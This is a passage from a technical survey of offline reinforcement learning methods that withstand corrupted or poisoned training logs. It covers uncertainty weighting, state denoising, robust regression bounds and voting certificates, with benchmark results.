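This stronger assumption leaves little for the weights to do. In the proof, all the weights equal 1 when ζ is at most $H\sqrt{nC\ln\mathcal N}$, so the algorithm uses ordinary regression. A short calculation suggests that ordinary regression would achieve the same bound for larger ζ too. Let D be the largest error of the fit at one step. The coverage assumption makes the sum of squared errors over the log at least $nCD^2$, and corruption and noise limit that sum to about $\ln\mathcal N+2\zeta D$. Combining the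 two gives

$$D\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln\mathcal N}{nC}}+\frac{2\zeta}{nC},$$

which adds up over H steps to a bound of the same order. The weights should therefore matter most when a log has gaps, and only the less transparent first version of the bound applies there.

Ye and colleagues also present their linear dependence on ζ as an improvement on Zhang and colleagues' square-root dependence, which comes from the case of incomplete coverage. Under uniform coverage, Zhang and colleagues already had a bound linear in the corruption rate, although only for linear models.

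### When ζ is unknown

The algorithm sets α to $H\sqrt{\ln\mathcal N}/\zeta$, so its user has to know the total corruption ζ. If α is too large, false records keep too much influence, and if it is too small, accurate records lose weight unnecessarily. A hospital that could calculate ζ would probably know enough about its errors to correct many of them.

Ye and colleagues suggest setting α in proportion to 1/√n when ζ is unknown. They base this on a result from online learning, where the choice preserves the clean-data rate as long as ζ is at most of order √n. They otherwise leave unknown corruption as an open problem. It may have no general solution, since Zhang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can adapt to an unknown corruption rate when coverage is incomplete.

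### UWMSG

Computing the exact uncertainty for a neural network would mean searching over pairs of networks for every record. The practical version, uncertainty-weighted MSG (UWMSG), measures disagreement within an ensemble instead. It trains ten Q functions, each with its own Bellman targets, and minimises

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\left[\frac{\big(r+\gamma Q'_k(s',a')-Q_k(s,a)\big)^2}{\sigma(s,a)^2}\right],\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

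Here $Q'_k$ is a slowly updated copy of $Q_k$, and σ is ρ times the standard deviation of the ten estimates for (s, a), limited to the range from 1 to 10. The tuning parameter ρ replaces 1/α. With ρ = 0.5, a record keeps its full weight until the standard deviation exceeds 2. At a standard deviation of 10, its weight is 1/25, and no weight falls below 1/100. The policy maximises the mean of the ten estimates minus 4 or 6 standard deviations, as in ordinary MSG.

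The argument for using disagreement comes from linear regression. If the noise in the targets is normal with a variance of 1, the estimate for a feature vector φ has a standard deviation of exactly $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, the linear form of the uncertainty. This result isn't guaranteed to hold for deep networks. UWMSG also departs from the theory by computing the weights without the inner iteration and by applying the penalty when training the policy instead of subtracting it from the targets. Its weight falls with the square of the disagreement, while the theory uses the first power. The main text gives a formula closer to the theory, but the appendix gives the one above, so anyone reproducing the results should check the code.

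The theoretical uncertainty does not depend on the targets, but disagreement within an ensemble can. If a false next state lies outside the data, the ten networks may extrapolate to different values there, which makes their estimates for (s, a) differ. This may help UWMSG detect some false records. However, if many records contain the same error, all ten networks can learn it and give similar estimates, so those records would keep their full weight.

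### Results against false rewards and next states

Ye and colleagues tested UWMSG on the "medium" log for HalfCheetah and the "medium-replay" logs for Walker2d and Hopper. Each algorithm trained for 3 million updates on a corrupted log. The table shows unnormalised returns averaged over ten random seeds. The scale is the size of the noise or, for reversed rewards, the factor ε in −εr. MSG is a direct control because leaving out one option in the code repository, *Uncertainty Weighted MSG for Offline RL with Data Corruption*, turns UWMSG into MSG.

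| Robot and corruption | Rate | Scale | MSG | UWMSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random rewards | 20% | 30 | 4,340 | 7,300 |
| HalfCheetah, random next states | 20% | 2 | 213 | 1,425 |
| HalfCheetah, reversed rewards | 20% | 3 | 243 | 1,017 |
| HalfCheetah, adversarial next states | 30% | 1.2 | −87 | 4,144 |
| Walker2d, random rewards | 30% | 30 | 539 | 2,190 |
| Walker2d, random next states | 10% | 0.5 | 2,123 | 2,279 |
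| Walker2d, reversed rewards | 20% | 3 | 606 | 1,433 |
| Walker2d, adversarial next states | 10% | 0.3 | 506 | 946 |
| Hopper, random rewards | 20% | 30 | 1,600 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, random next states | 10% | 0.5 | 1,553 | 2,116 |
| Hopper, reversed rewards | 10% | 5 | 651 | 751 |
| Hopper, adversarial next states | 10% | 0.5 | 718 | 931 |

UWMSG did better than MSG in all twelve cases. Its overall average return was 2,213, which is 104% higher than MSG's 1,084. EDAC averaged 630, and SAC-N, another ensemble method, averaged 607. About two thirds of the gain over MSG comes from HalfCheetah, where returns are larger. UWMSG's average return was 195% higher than MSG's on HalfCheetah, 81% higher on Walker2d and 29% higher on Hopper.

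Some of the differences are uncertain. With random next states on Walker2d, UWMSG led by 156 points, but the standard deviation across seeds was more than 700 for both methods. With random rewards on HalfCheetah, MSG's standard deviation was 3,959, nearly as large as its mean, so some of its runs probably failed while others did well. SAC-N scored 7,358 there, slightly more than UWMSG.

The learning curves fit the earlier account of how errors spread through bootstrapping. EDAC and SAC-N sometimes improved at first and then collapsed, and Ye and colleagues suggest that the effect of corruption takes time to accumulate through the targets. UWMSG trained more steadily, though its returns fell as the corruption rate rose, and false next states did more harm than false rewards at lower levels of corruption.

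The comparison favours UWMSG in two ways. The researchers tuned ρ separately for each case, choosing from five values, while MSG has no such parameter. They also compared UWMSG only with other ensemble methods, leaving out IQL and behaviour cloning, which often withstand corruption better than ensembles. The tests do not cover corrupted states or actions, but later tests of UWMSG do.

### Rare but correct records

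The main objection to uncertainty weighting is that accurate records can be rare too. If the rare record in the linear example is correct and all targets contain independent noise of the same size, reducing its weight raises the standard error of the estimate by about 29%. In a treatment log, the records that lose weight could be those of patients with an unusual disease, so the method would learn least about patients for whom evidence is already scarce.

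Ye and colleagues partly address this problem by proving that, under the well-explored assumption, weighting cannot make the coverage coefficient worse than 1/C. But that assumption requires evidence about every part of the environment, so the proof is of little help when a log contains only a few cases of a disease. In practice, the minimum weight of 1/100 keeps UWMSG from ignoring any record, and ρ controls how unusual a record must be before it loses weight.

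Giving an accurate record less weight also does less harm than it might seem, because a pessimistic algorithm would avoid a treatment with only one record even if that record had its full weight. The loss matters more when a few accurate records would have been enough to justify a better treatment.

### Later extensions

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) extends the weights to methods that learn the transition probabilities directly. A record's uncertainty is measured by how much two possible models can differ in their predictions for it while nearly agreeing on the other records. Under uniform coverage, the corruption term in the offline bound again shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a fixed amount of corruption. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can only change the probabilities of next states that were already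 possible. It does not cover the standard random test, because the noise in that test can produce impossible states.

Another difficulty is that the corruption term dζ/n exceeds ζ itself when a model has more features than the log has episodes. Tran and colleagues study the case where only k of the d features matter. They find that subtracting a separate penalty for each state and action, as CR-PEVI does, can be so pessimistic that the usual analysis fails. Their alternative combines robust regression with an actor-critic method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. With corruption rate c, its error from corruption is of order √(kc), ignoring factors for coverage and episode length. The method still takes c as an input, so it does not solve the problem of unknown corruption.

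Yang, Wang and colleagues base their weights on entropy, using an uncertainty model that covers all four fields. The weights in CR-PEVI depend only on the recorded state and action, so they can miss a false state. If a healthy patient's blood pressure is falsely recorded as low, the record may fall among many genuine cases of low blood pressure, where its uncertainty is low and it keeps its full weight.

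## What can be done about wrong states?

A wrong reward or next state puts an error in the target of a regression, while a wrong state puts one in the input. This difference matters even when a straight line would fit the correct data perfectly.

### Noise in the input

Suppose that the correct target is y = wx, where x is a sensor reading with a mean of zero. If zero-mean noise alters y, the fitted slope is still w on average, and a larger log brings it closer to w. Now suppose that y is correct but the log contains x + u, where u is noise unrelated to x. With many records, least squares gives the slope

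$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x+u,\,y)}{\mathrm{var}(x+u)}=w\,\frac{\mathrm{var}(x)}{\mathrm{var}(x)+\mathrm{var}(u)}.$$

The noise spreads the inputs out while the targets stay the same, so the fitted line is too flat. Collecting more records of the same quality does not correct the slope.

The standard random test adds uniform noise between −1 and 1 standard deviations to 30% of the records. The noise has a variance of one third of var(x) in those records, so var(u) = 0.1 var(x) over the whole dataset and the slope is w/1.1, or 0.91w. At a corruption scale of 2, the slope is 0.71w.

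Whether the flatter line is a mistake depends on where the policy will be used. If the monitors in a new ward are as noisy as the old charts, the flatter line is the best linear predictor available. In the standard test, the policy receives accurate states, so it reacts too weakly to them.

The bias can be larger when several readings move together. For example, suppose two readings each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and separate noise with a variance of 0.1 is added to each. If a target depends on their sum, the fitted slope is 95% of the true slope. The difference between the readings has a variance of only 0.1, but its noise has a variance of 0.2, so if a target depends on the difference, the fitted slope is one third of the true slope. A robot that balances by comparing two joint angles could therefore lose most of its response to a tilt. These figures are for linear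 models, and a neural network can stay closer to the correct values wherever accurate records are dense.

### From a small bias to a collapse

A bias of this size is consistent with the results for behaviour cloning, which loses about 10% of its score when 30% of the states are false. But it is too small to explain the collapse of EDAC and MSG, which begins at a corruption rate of 10%. At that rate, the slope in the simple example would still be 0.97w, so these methods must fail for another reason.

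One candidate is bootstrapping, which applies the bias again at every step. Suppose that a patient's condition x never changes and earns a reward of x at each step, so that V = wx. With γ = 0.99, the correct w satisfies w = 1 + 0.99w and equals 100. If the states are noisy and the next states are accurate, each fit shrinks the slope by a factor of 1.1:

$$w=\frac{1+0.99\,w}{1.1},\qquad w\approx 9.1.$$

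A 9% bias in one regression has become a 91% bias in the value function. If the condition instead fades by 10% per step, w falls from 9.2 to 4.8. Good and bad conditions then look more alike than they are. But this can only be part of the explanation, because IQL also bootstraps and it did much better than EDAC with false states.

The ensemble methods may suffer more because of how they train the policy. The noise alters every reading of the robot's state (11 for the hopper, 17 for the walker) and can produce postures that no robot could take. EDAC trains its policy to choose the action with the highest estimated value in every recorded state, including these impossible ones. The log contains at most one action for each impossible posture, so the choice depends on extrapolated values. IQL instead imitates the recorded action, and without that step it also failed in the earlier test with all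 four fields corrupted.

Imitation has a different weakness, because a false state attaches the action to the wrong situation. In the treatment log, a patient with a blood pressure of 90 receives a low dose and recovers, but the recorded pressure is 60. Suppose patients whose pressure really is 60 have a value of 2, and this record raises the estimated Q value of the low dose to 3. The advantage is then 1, and IQL with β = 3 gives the record a weight of about 20, as if the physician's ordinary decision were an exceptionally good one for a much sicker patient.

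This error is probably not IQL's main problem on the simulated robots. The standard adversary should make it more likely, because it searches for states in which the recorded action has a low value, yet IQL scored about the same with adversarial states as with random ones.

### Smoothing the policy and values

The best-known defences against wrong states deal with readings that become wrong after training. In *RORL*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) showed why an offline policy may need such a defence. They trained CQL on a clean Walker2d log and then let an attacker alter each observation by up to 0.15 standard deviations, choosing the change that most affected the policy's action. As the attack grew stronger, the Q values deviated further and the return fell. Neighbouring states had very different values, which made the policy unstable.

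RORL trains ten Q functions and makes them smoother around the recorded states. For each recorded state s and action a, it searches a small box around s for the state ŝ at which Q changes most. With δ = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a), it adds the penalty

$$(1-\tau)\max(\delta,0)^2+\tau\min(\delta,0)^2,\qquad \tau\le 0.5.$$

At τ below 0.5, an overestimate at the neighbouring state costs more than an underestimate of the same size. (This τ is separate from the expectile in IQL.)

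Smoothing alone can spread high values into dangerous states just outside the data, such as a posture from which the robot will fall. RORL therefore also lowers the Q values of the policy's actions at neighbouring states by their standard deviation across the ensemble. A third penalty discourages the policy from acting differently in s and in the worst nearby state.

With observations altered by up to 0.3 standard deviations, RORL withstood attacks better than EDAC and SAC-10, an ensemble of ten Q functions without the extra penalties. On Walker2d, removing the uncertainty penalty did the most harm and removing the smoothing of Q did the least. The smoothing did not reduce performance on accurate observations. RORL averaged 85.7 across 15 clean logs, compared with a published 82.9 for EDAC.

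Yang, Bai and colleagues also found that random noise at test time was not an effective attack on the ensemble methods. The comparison with corrupted logs is only a rough one, because the noise in the logs is larger. Still, it suggests that tolerance of a noisy sensor is a poor predictor of tolerance of noisy training data.

### Reconstructing the state with DMBP

Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, leave the policy as it is and try to recover the true state before the policy acts. Their Diffusion Model-Based Predictor works with any offline policy that takes a state as input. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from examples.

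The training data are sequences of states and actions from a clean log. For each state $s_t$, the procedure picks one of ten noise levels i and computes

$$s_t^i=\sqrt{1-\sigma_i^2}\;s_t+\sigma_i\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The network sees the noisy state, the level i, the previous action and the four preceding states, and it learns to predict the noise ε. Subtracting the prediction gives an estimate of the true state:

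$$\bar s_t=\frac{s_t^i-\sigma_i\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{1-\sigma_i^2}}.$$

DMBP only needs to correct small and medium errors, whereas an image generator is trained to start from pure noise. With DMBP's published settings, $\sigma_i$ rises from 0.01 to about 0.16, in the original units of the state.

After training, the procedure treats each new observation as a state at some noise level k and works down to zero. Leaving out factors close to 1, one step is

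$$\hat s^{\,i-1}\approx\frac{\sigma_{i-1}^2}{\sigma_i^2}\,\hat s^{\,i}+\Big(1-\frac{\sigma_{i-1}^2}{\sigma_i^2}\Big)\bar s^{\,(i)}+\text{a little fresh noise},$$

where $\bar s^{\,(i)}$ is the network's current estimate of the true state. Each step moves the observation part of the way towards the estimate, and the last step, which adds no noise, goes all the way. Because the result is partly random, DMBP runs the procedure 50 times in parallel and averages the results. The policy acts on this average, which then joins the history for the next step.

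The history and the previous action show which states are plausible. Suppose they predict a joint angle of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.05, and a sensor with a standard error of 0.10 reads 0.60. If both errors are normal and independent, the best estimate gives the prediction four times the weight of the reading and is 0.52. DMBP has to learn a similar compromise for all the readings together. Its network emphasizes the latest reconstructed state, because Yang and Xu found that a plain network with all the inputs side by side estimated the noise poorly.

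### Keeping errors from accumulating

During ordinary training the history consists of true states, but after deployment it consists of DMBP's reconstructions. An error in one reconstruction makes the next less accurate, and the network has not been trained to handle such errors.

Yang and Xu therefore train on M consecutive states at a time. The network denoises the first with a true history, puts its reconstruction into that history, uses it to denoise the second, and so on. The loss adds up the errors at all M steps:

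$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{m=t}^{t+M-1}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(s_m^i,a_{m-1},h_{m-1},i)-\epsilon_m\big\|^2\right].$$

The history $h_{m-1}$ contains recorded states from before step t and reconstructed ones from step t onwards. With M = 1, the loss is the usual diffusion loss. On an expert Hopper log, errors accumulated severely with M = 1, and this worsened as training went on. Results improved with longer sequences until M reached about 6. The paper uses M = 6 for Hopper, 2 for HalfCheetah and 4 for Walker2d.

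The derivation assumes that the first state is known exactly. This is a problem when a miscalibrated sensor reads 10 points too low from the start, because every later reading will be consistent with the false history. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) tests observations with such offsets and reports that DMBP underperforms on its own. It adds a forecasting module that estimates and removes the offset before DMBP handles the remaining noise. It also notes that users must set the number of denoising steps by hand for each scale and type of noise.

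### Results with noisy observations

The table shows mean scores over the three walking robots, computed from Yang and Xu's results. All policies learned from clean medium-replay logs. Diffusion QL is an offline method whose policy is itself a diffusion model. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.15. The action attack picks the observation that most changes the policy's action, and the value attack picks the one that leads to the action with the lowest Q value. Both attacks have a limit of 0.15 for Walker2d and 0.10 for the other robots.

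| Policy | No noise | Gaussian noise | With DMBP | Action attack | With DMBP | Value attack | With DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 74.6 | 37.0 | 66.3 | 26.9 | 71.3 | 63.4 | 70.7 |
| TD3+BC | 70.3 | 16.7 | 62.2 | 14.0 | 57.1 | 23.4 | 67.2 |
| Diffusion QL | 78.8 | 20.4 | 69.4 | 13.1 | 46.3 | 45.1 | 56.4 |
| RORL | 86.2 | 56.9 | 83.9 | 52.0 | 83.4 | 71.5 | 85.3 |

DMBP recovers most of the loss from Gaussian noise for all four policies. Without DMBP, RORL tolerates noise better than the other three, but adding DMBP still raises its score by 27 points, so RORL's smoothing and DMBP's denoising can work together.

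DMBP recovers less of the lost score on expert logs. With Gaussian noise of 0.10 on HalfCheetah and Hopper and 0.15 on Walker2d, CQL's mean score falls from 103.6 to 36.9, and DMBP raises it to 57.6. Expert logs contain few examples of unusual postures, which may leave the denoiser with too little to learn from. DMBP can also lower the score. On the expert Hopper task under the value attack, RORL scores 79.8 without DMBP and 59.4 with it.

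The attacks are fairly weak, because the attacker tries only 20 random observations at each step and keeps the worst. When DMBP is used, the attacker denoises all 20 before choosing among the results, so the attack takes the defence into account. An attacker who used gradients to search for observations that mislead the denoiser might do more damage.

DMBP can also fill in readings from a dead sensor. It starts the missing readings as pure noise and refines them over 100 noise levels. At each level, it sets the known readings to their observed values plus a matching amount of noise. Policies trained on medium-replay logs lost little performance when one to five readings were missing.

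### If the log itself is false

Both methods assume that the training log is clean. Yang and Xu say they aim mainly for robustness at test time, and both they and Yang, Zhong and colleagues put RORL in the same category. In the standard corruption test, the policy learns from false states but is evaluated on clean ones, so a denoiser placed in front of it has nothing to remove.

Training DMBP on the corrupted log would not teach it to clean that log, because training treats the recorded state as the correct answer. If the log contains s + u instead of s, the procedure adds further noise ε to s + u, and the network learns to remove ε and keep u. Random errors in a target normally average out over many records, but here the same error u is in both the input and the target, so keeping it reduces the loss.

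The histories would be unreliable too. If each state independently has a 30% chance of being corrupted, the current state and the four before it would all be accurate only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The training sequences for Hopper contain ten states each, and only 3% of those sequences would have no corrupted states.

*ADG* (Yang, Xu et al.) makes the same objection to using DMBP on a corrupted log. Existing diffusion models are designed for training data that are either all clean or all equally noisy, and an ordinary model can overfit to even a small number of false points.

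RORL's boxes would usually be too small to reach the true state. In the tests with large attacks, they extended at most 0.07 standard deviations around each recorded state, while the standard corruption moves each reading by up to a full standard deviation. Smoothing within them would mostly spread the false record's value to its immediate neighbours. Larger boxes could reach the true state, but they would also blur real differences between states. RORL is also built on a type of ensemble method that tends to fail on corrupted logs.

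### What helps during training

A simple measure that does help is to put all the readings on the same scale. Yang, Zhong and colleagues compute one mean and one variance for each dimension from the states and next states together:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N(s_i+s'_i),\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N\big[(s_i-\mu)^2+(s'_i-\mu)^2\big].$$

They then subtract μ from every state and next state and divide by σ. They pool the two fields because corruption can affect each independently. Using the same μ and σ for both also ensures that the value network receives the same input for a given posture in either field.

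The paper's charts show that normalisation improved IQL in most settings on the medium-replay and medium-expert logs, but the paper gives no figures for the gain. Earlier work on clean data had found no significant benefit from normalisation. With all four fields corrupted, removing normalisation from Robust IQL lowered its average score, but removing the Huber loss lowered it more.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues suggest that normalisation keeps readings with large values from dominating. Normalisation cannot remove the bias in the linear example. The test scales its noise to each reading's standard deviation, σ, so dividing by σ leaves the ratio of noise to signal unchanged. Normalisation more likely helps by making optimisation easier. The corruption barely affects σ, which is only about 2.5% too large when 30% of the states are false and the next states are accurate.

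With random false states, the complete Robust IQL method has a mean score of 39.4 and IQL 33.5, a much smaller improvement than with false next states. When the states are corrupted adversarially, Robust IQL scores 52.2 and IQL 34.4. But IQL did better on Hopper with random false states at a corruption scale of 2, scoring 69.7 to Robust IQL's 55.8.

The Huber loss may contribute less here because a false state leaves the target correct, so there may be few extreme targets to limit. Consistent with this, Yang, Zhong and colleagues chose δ = 0.1 for random false states on all three robots, the value that behaved most like squared error in their tuning experiments. They found false states the hardest kind of corruption for Robust IQL and attributed this to the additional distribution shift, since the policy trains on states unlike those it will meet.

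Uncertainty weighting helps even less. In the same tests, UWMSG had a mean score of 5.0 with random false states, compared with 2.1 for MSG.

Using past states, as Decision Transformer and DMBP do, appears more promising. Decision Transformer scored well above Robust IQL when the data contained random false states, and Yang, Zhong and colleagues propose adding history to their own method. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* instead changes the optimiser to favour network parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly.

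Even a perfect detector of false states would not fully solve the problem. *ADG* removed exactly the corrupted records from logs with random false states and trained five algorithms on the rest. None fully regained its performance on clean data, and the shortfall was greater when the logs were small. Decision Transformer and a robust variant of it failed on the sequences broken by the deletions, which is a reason to repair false states instead of deleting them. ADG repairs them with a diffusion model designed for partly corrupted logs.

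## How much corruption can be tolerated with a guarantee?

Each defence described so far suits corruption in one or two fields. Another kind of protection depends on how many records are false, whichever fields are affected. Zhang and colleagues proved the basic results for this kind, assuming an attacker who can replace up to cN of the N records with anything.

### A loss that no method can avoid

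The analysis concerns linear Markov decision processes. In these, d known features φ(s, a) describe each state and action, and the expected reward and the probability of every next state are linear in the features:

$$\mathbb E[r\mid s,a]=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta,\qquad P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu(s').$$

A plain table of states and actions is a special case with one feature for each state-action pair, so d is the number of pairs. Expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each episode has H steps.

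For any learning method, there is an environment of this kind in which the attacker can cause a loss of order dHc. Suppose a log has 10,000 records spread evenly over 10 state-action pairs, and c is 1%, so the attacker can change 100 records. Spreading the changes evenly would alter 10 of each pair's 1,000 records and move each average reward by at most 0.01. Concentrating all 100 changes on one pair would move its average by up to 0.1, which is d times c. If the log is uneven, some pair has fewer than 1,000 records, and the attacker can move its average further.

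Suppose that action A has an average recorded reward of 0.60 and action B has 0.55. A is better by 0.05 if the log is clean, but B is better by 0.05 if the attacker raised A's average from 0.50. Both situations produce the same log, so the learner cannot distinguish them from the log. Whichever action it chooses, it loses 0.05 per step in one of the two situations. In the formal proof, the agent reaches a state where it repeats the same choice for the rest of the episode, which multiplies the loss by roughly H.

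The attacker in the proof hides a good action instead of promoting a bad one. The least recorded state-action pair gives a reward of 1 with probability dc and 0 otherwise. With the numbers above, about 100 of its 1,000 records contain a reward of 1, and the attacker can erase all of these rewards if there are no more than 100. The exact number varies by chance, but the attack works with a probability of at least one quarter.

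Collecting more data does not help. With a million records, the attacker can change 10,000 of the 100,000 that belong to one pair and still move that pair's average by 0.1. Adding states and actions makes the problem worse. If the original 10,000 records cover 100 pairs, each pair has only 100, and the attacker can replace every record for one of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once d reaches about 1/c.

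This differs from standard results in robust statistics, where the error in estimating a mean need not grow with the number of dimensions. Here the learner must estimate a separate reward for every state-action pair from one pool of data, and the attacker can use the whole corruption budget on one of these estimates. The same bound would apply even if the learner could choose in advance how often each pair appears in the log.

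The bound is for the worst-case environment, and many environments are safer. In the example, an attacker who can change only rewards cannot reverse the ranking of two actions if their average recorded rewards would otherwise differ by more than 0.1. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) characterises which linear environments are vulnerable to reward poisoning and which are intrinsically robust.

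### Robust value iteration

Zhang and colleagues also give a method, robust least-squares value iteration (R-LSVI), that comes close to this limit. Like CR-PEVI, it works backwards through the episode and subtracts a pessimistic penalty. But it uses robust regression to fit a linear function of the features to the targets, instead of weighting records by their uncertainty.

R-LSVI can use any regression method whose error has a known bound even when a fraction c of the examples have arbitrary features and targets, so its guarantee covers false entries in all four fields. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, ordinary least squares qualifies, since bounded features and targets limit how much one record can change the fit.

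The guarantee is strongest when the log covers everything. Let ξ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the log's distribution. For a table, ξ is the share of the log that belongs to the rarest pair, so it is 0.1 for the even log with 10 pairs. R-LSVI then needs no penalty. If σ measures the noise in the rewards, its policy falls short of the best one by at most about

$$\frac{(\sigma+H)\sqrt{H^3\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}}{\xi\sqrt N}+\frac{(\sigma+H)\,H^2c}{\xi}.$$

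The first term goes to zero as the logged dataset grows, but the second does not. The features have length at most 1, so ξ, which measures coverage, is at most 1/d. When ξ equals 1/d and the rewards have little noise, the second term is about H³dc. This matches the lower bound in d and c but is larger by a factor of H².

That factor matters in practice. With d = 10, H = 10 and c = 1%, the lower bound is of order 1, while the upper bound is of order 100, which exceeds the highest possible return of 10. Ignoring constants, the corruption term in the upper bound falls below 10 only if c is below 0.1%.

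However, the method does not need the values of c or ξ, as long as its regression method does not need them either. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) reuses R-LSVI as a component for learning from people's judgements.

### When the log has gaps

Most logs do not cover every action well. For these, Zhang and colleagues compare the learned policy with any policy that the log covers. They measure coverage by the relative condition number κ. In the tabular case, κ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the comparison policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the log. If the comparison policy gives a drug in 20% of decisions and the log contains it in 2%, κ is at least 10.

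With a suitable penalty, the part of the bound that remains in a large log is

$$\big((\sigma+H)H+H^2\sqrt d\big)\sqrt{d\,\kappa\, c}.$$

The loss now depends on the square root of the corruption rate c, so reducing c from 1% to 0.25% only halves √c, from 0.1 to 0.05. In exchange, the log doesn't have to cover bad actions at all, and the comparison policy doesn't have to be optimal.

Corruption makes the penalty harder to design, because false records can make a rarely tried action look well supported. R-LSVI allows for this by adding c to its measure of coverage. The table compares the resulting penalty with one from earlier work on online learning, for H = 1 and c = 1%. ν is a pair's share of the log, and the formulas omit constants and terms that do not depend on c.

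| Share of the log, ν | Earlier penalty, Hc/ν | R-LSVI, H√(c/(ν + c)) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1.00 |

The earlier penalty is tighter for common pairs but far exceeds any possible error for rare ones. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with a million records and three features. The earlier penalty grew rapidly as coverage in one direction shrank, while theirs stayed stable.

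### Why the corruption rate has to be known

The R-LSVI penalty depends on the corruption rate c, so the user has to supply c or an upper bound on it. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this requirement when coverage is incomplete.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 patient records, 200 for drug A and 9,800 for drug B. Drug A is recorded as succeeding in 150 cases, or 75%, and drug B in half. If the log is clean, A is better. But if an attacker can change a fraction c = 1% of the records, they could have changed 100 of A's from failure to success, in which case A really succeeded in only 50 cases, or 25%.

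A method that finds the best treatment in every sufficiently large clean log must choose A here, because the log could be clean. If the log is corrupted, the method loses 0.25 per patient. If A has only 100 records, all showing success, the attacker could have changed all of them, and the loss rises to 0.5. By the theorem, for every c up to one half, any method whose error vanishes on clean data loses at least this much in some environment, with probability at least one quarter.

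A method given c = 1% could avoid the trap by choosing B, which the log covers very well. But whenever the log was clean, it would miss a better drug. A hospital that sets c too high therefore gives worse treatment, and a larger log does not fix this.

In online learning, the program could give each drug to half of the patients. Drug A would then have 5,000 records, so the attacker's 100 changes could move its success rate by only 2 percentage points. One online method uses a policy that explores widely to tolerate an unknown c in this way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that corruption is strictly harder to withstand offline.

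### More features than trajectories

The bounds above also become useless when a log has fewer trajectories than features. For this case, Tran and colleagues assume that only k of the d features matter. The learner does not know which k, and the attacker alters up to a fraction c of the trajectories.

When the log covers all directions, value iteration still works if it uses sparse regression, which fits a solution with few nonzero weights. The corruption term is then of order H³k√c/ξ, compared with H³√d·c/ξ for R-LSVI under the same assumptions. With k = 5 and c = 1%, the sparse method's term is smaller only if d is above 2,500.

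Incomplete coverage is harder to handle because value iteration needs a penalty for every state and action. Its policy picks the actions with the highest estimates, so an overestimate anywhere can make it choose the wrong action. If the relevant features were known, the penalty could depend on those alone. Since they are unknown, the penalty has to account for the worst-case set of 2k features, which can differ for every state and action.

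Suppose k is 5 and each of 10,000 features is active in 1% of states. A fixed set of ten features then has 0.1 active members on average. But about 100 features are active in any given state, so the least favourable set of ten for that state nearly always has ten active members. If the log covers all features equally, the squared penalty is proportional to the number of active members, so it is about 100 times as large as for a fixed set. In Tran and colleagues' example, each feature is active half the time and the factor is only 2. Both calculations concern an upper bound, so they show that the usual proof fails but not that value iteration would perform badly.

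Tran and colleagues' actor-critic method avoids the problem by fixing a policy before estimating its value. The critic considers weight vectors that stay close to the robust regression estimates and have at most k nonzero entries, and picks the ones that give the policy the lowest value at the starting state. Only this value has to be pessimistic. The actor then makes actions with high estimated values more likely.

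With the factors for coverage and episode length included, the method's loss in a large log is of order

$$H^3\sqrt{\kappa\,k\,c},$$

which does not grow with d. The other main term, the error from limited data, shrinks only as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many trajectories.

The method is also impractical so far. The most accurate regression is computationally intractable in general, and a faster one replaces √c with $c^{1/4}$, which raises that factor from 0.1 to 0.32 when c = 1%. Even with the faster regression, the critic has to search over sets of k features, and Tran and colleagues leave open how to do this in polynomial time.

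### Certificates by voting

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that bounds of this kind offer qualitative insight at best, because they measure the distance to an optimal policy that nobody can obtain in practice. The examples above support this objection, since some bounds exceed the highest possible return even at small corruption rates. A certificate, by contrast, applies to one particular log and training procedure. It states either how many changes to the data can be made without altering a particular action, or a return that the policy will still reach.

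*COPA* introduced the first such certificates for poisoned offline data. Its method splits the log into u parts, usually 30 or 50, and trains a separate policy on each. A hash function assigns each trajectory to a part using only that trajectory's contents, so altering one trajectory never moves another to a different part. For Atari games, the function adds up all the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by u.

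When the system has to act, the u policies vote, and the action with the most votes wins. COPA counts every added or removed trajectory as one change, so a replaced trajectory counts as two. Each change can affect at most one policy. If $n_a$ policies vote for the winning action a, the action is safe against

$$K=\left\lfloor\frac{n_a-\max_{a'\neq a}\big(n_{a'}+\mathbf 1[a'\text{ beats }a\text{ in a tie}]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

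changes. The division by 2 is there because a policy that switches sides takes a vote from one action and gives it to another.

Suppose 35 of 50 policies in a car vote to brake, 15 vote to accelerate, and ties go to braking. The margin is 20, so K is 10. An attacker could add or remove any ten trajectories, or replace any five, and the car would still brake. This holds whether the attacker altered states, actions, rewards or next states.

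With 50 policies, K is at most 25, even if the vote is unanimous and however many trajectories the log contains. Splitting the log into more parts raises this limit but leaves each policy less data to learn from.

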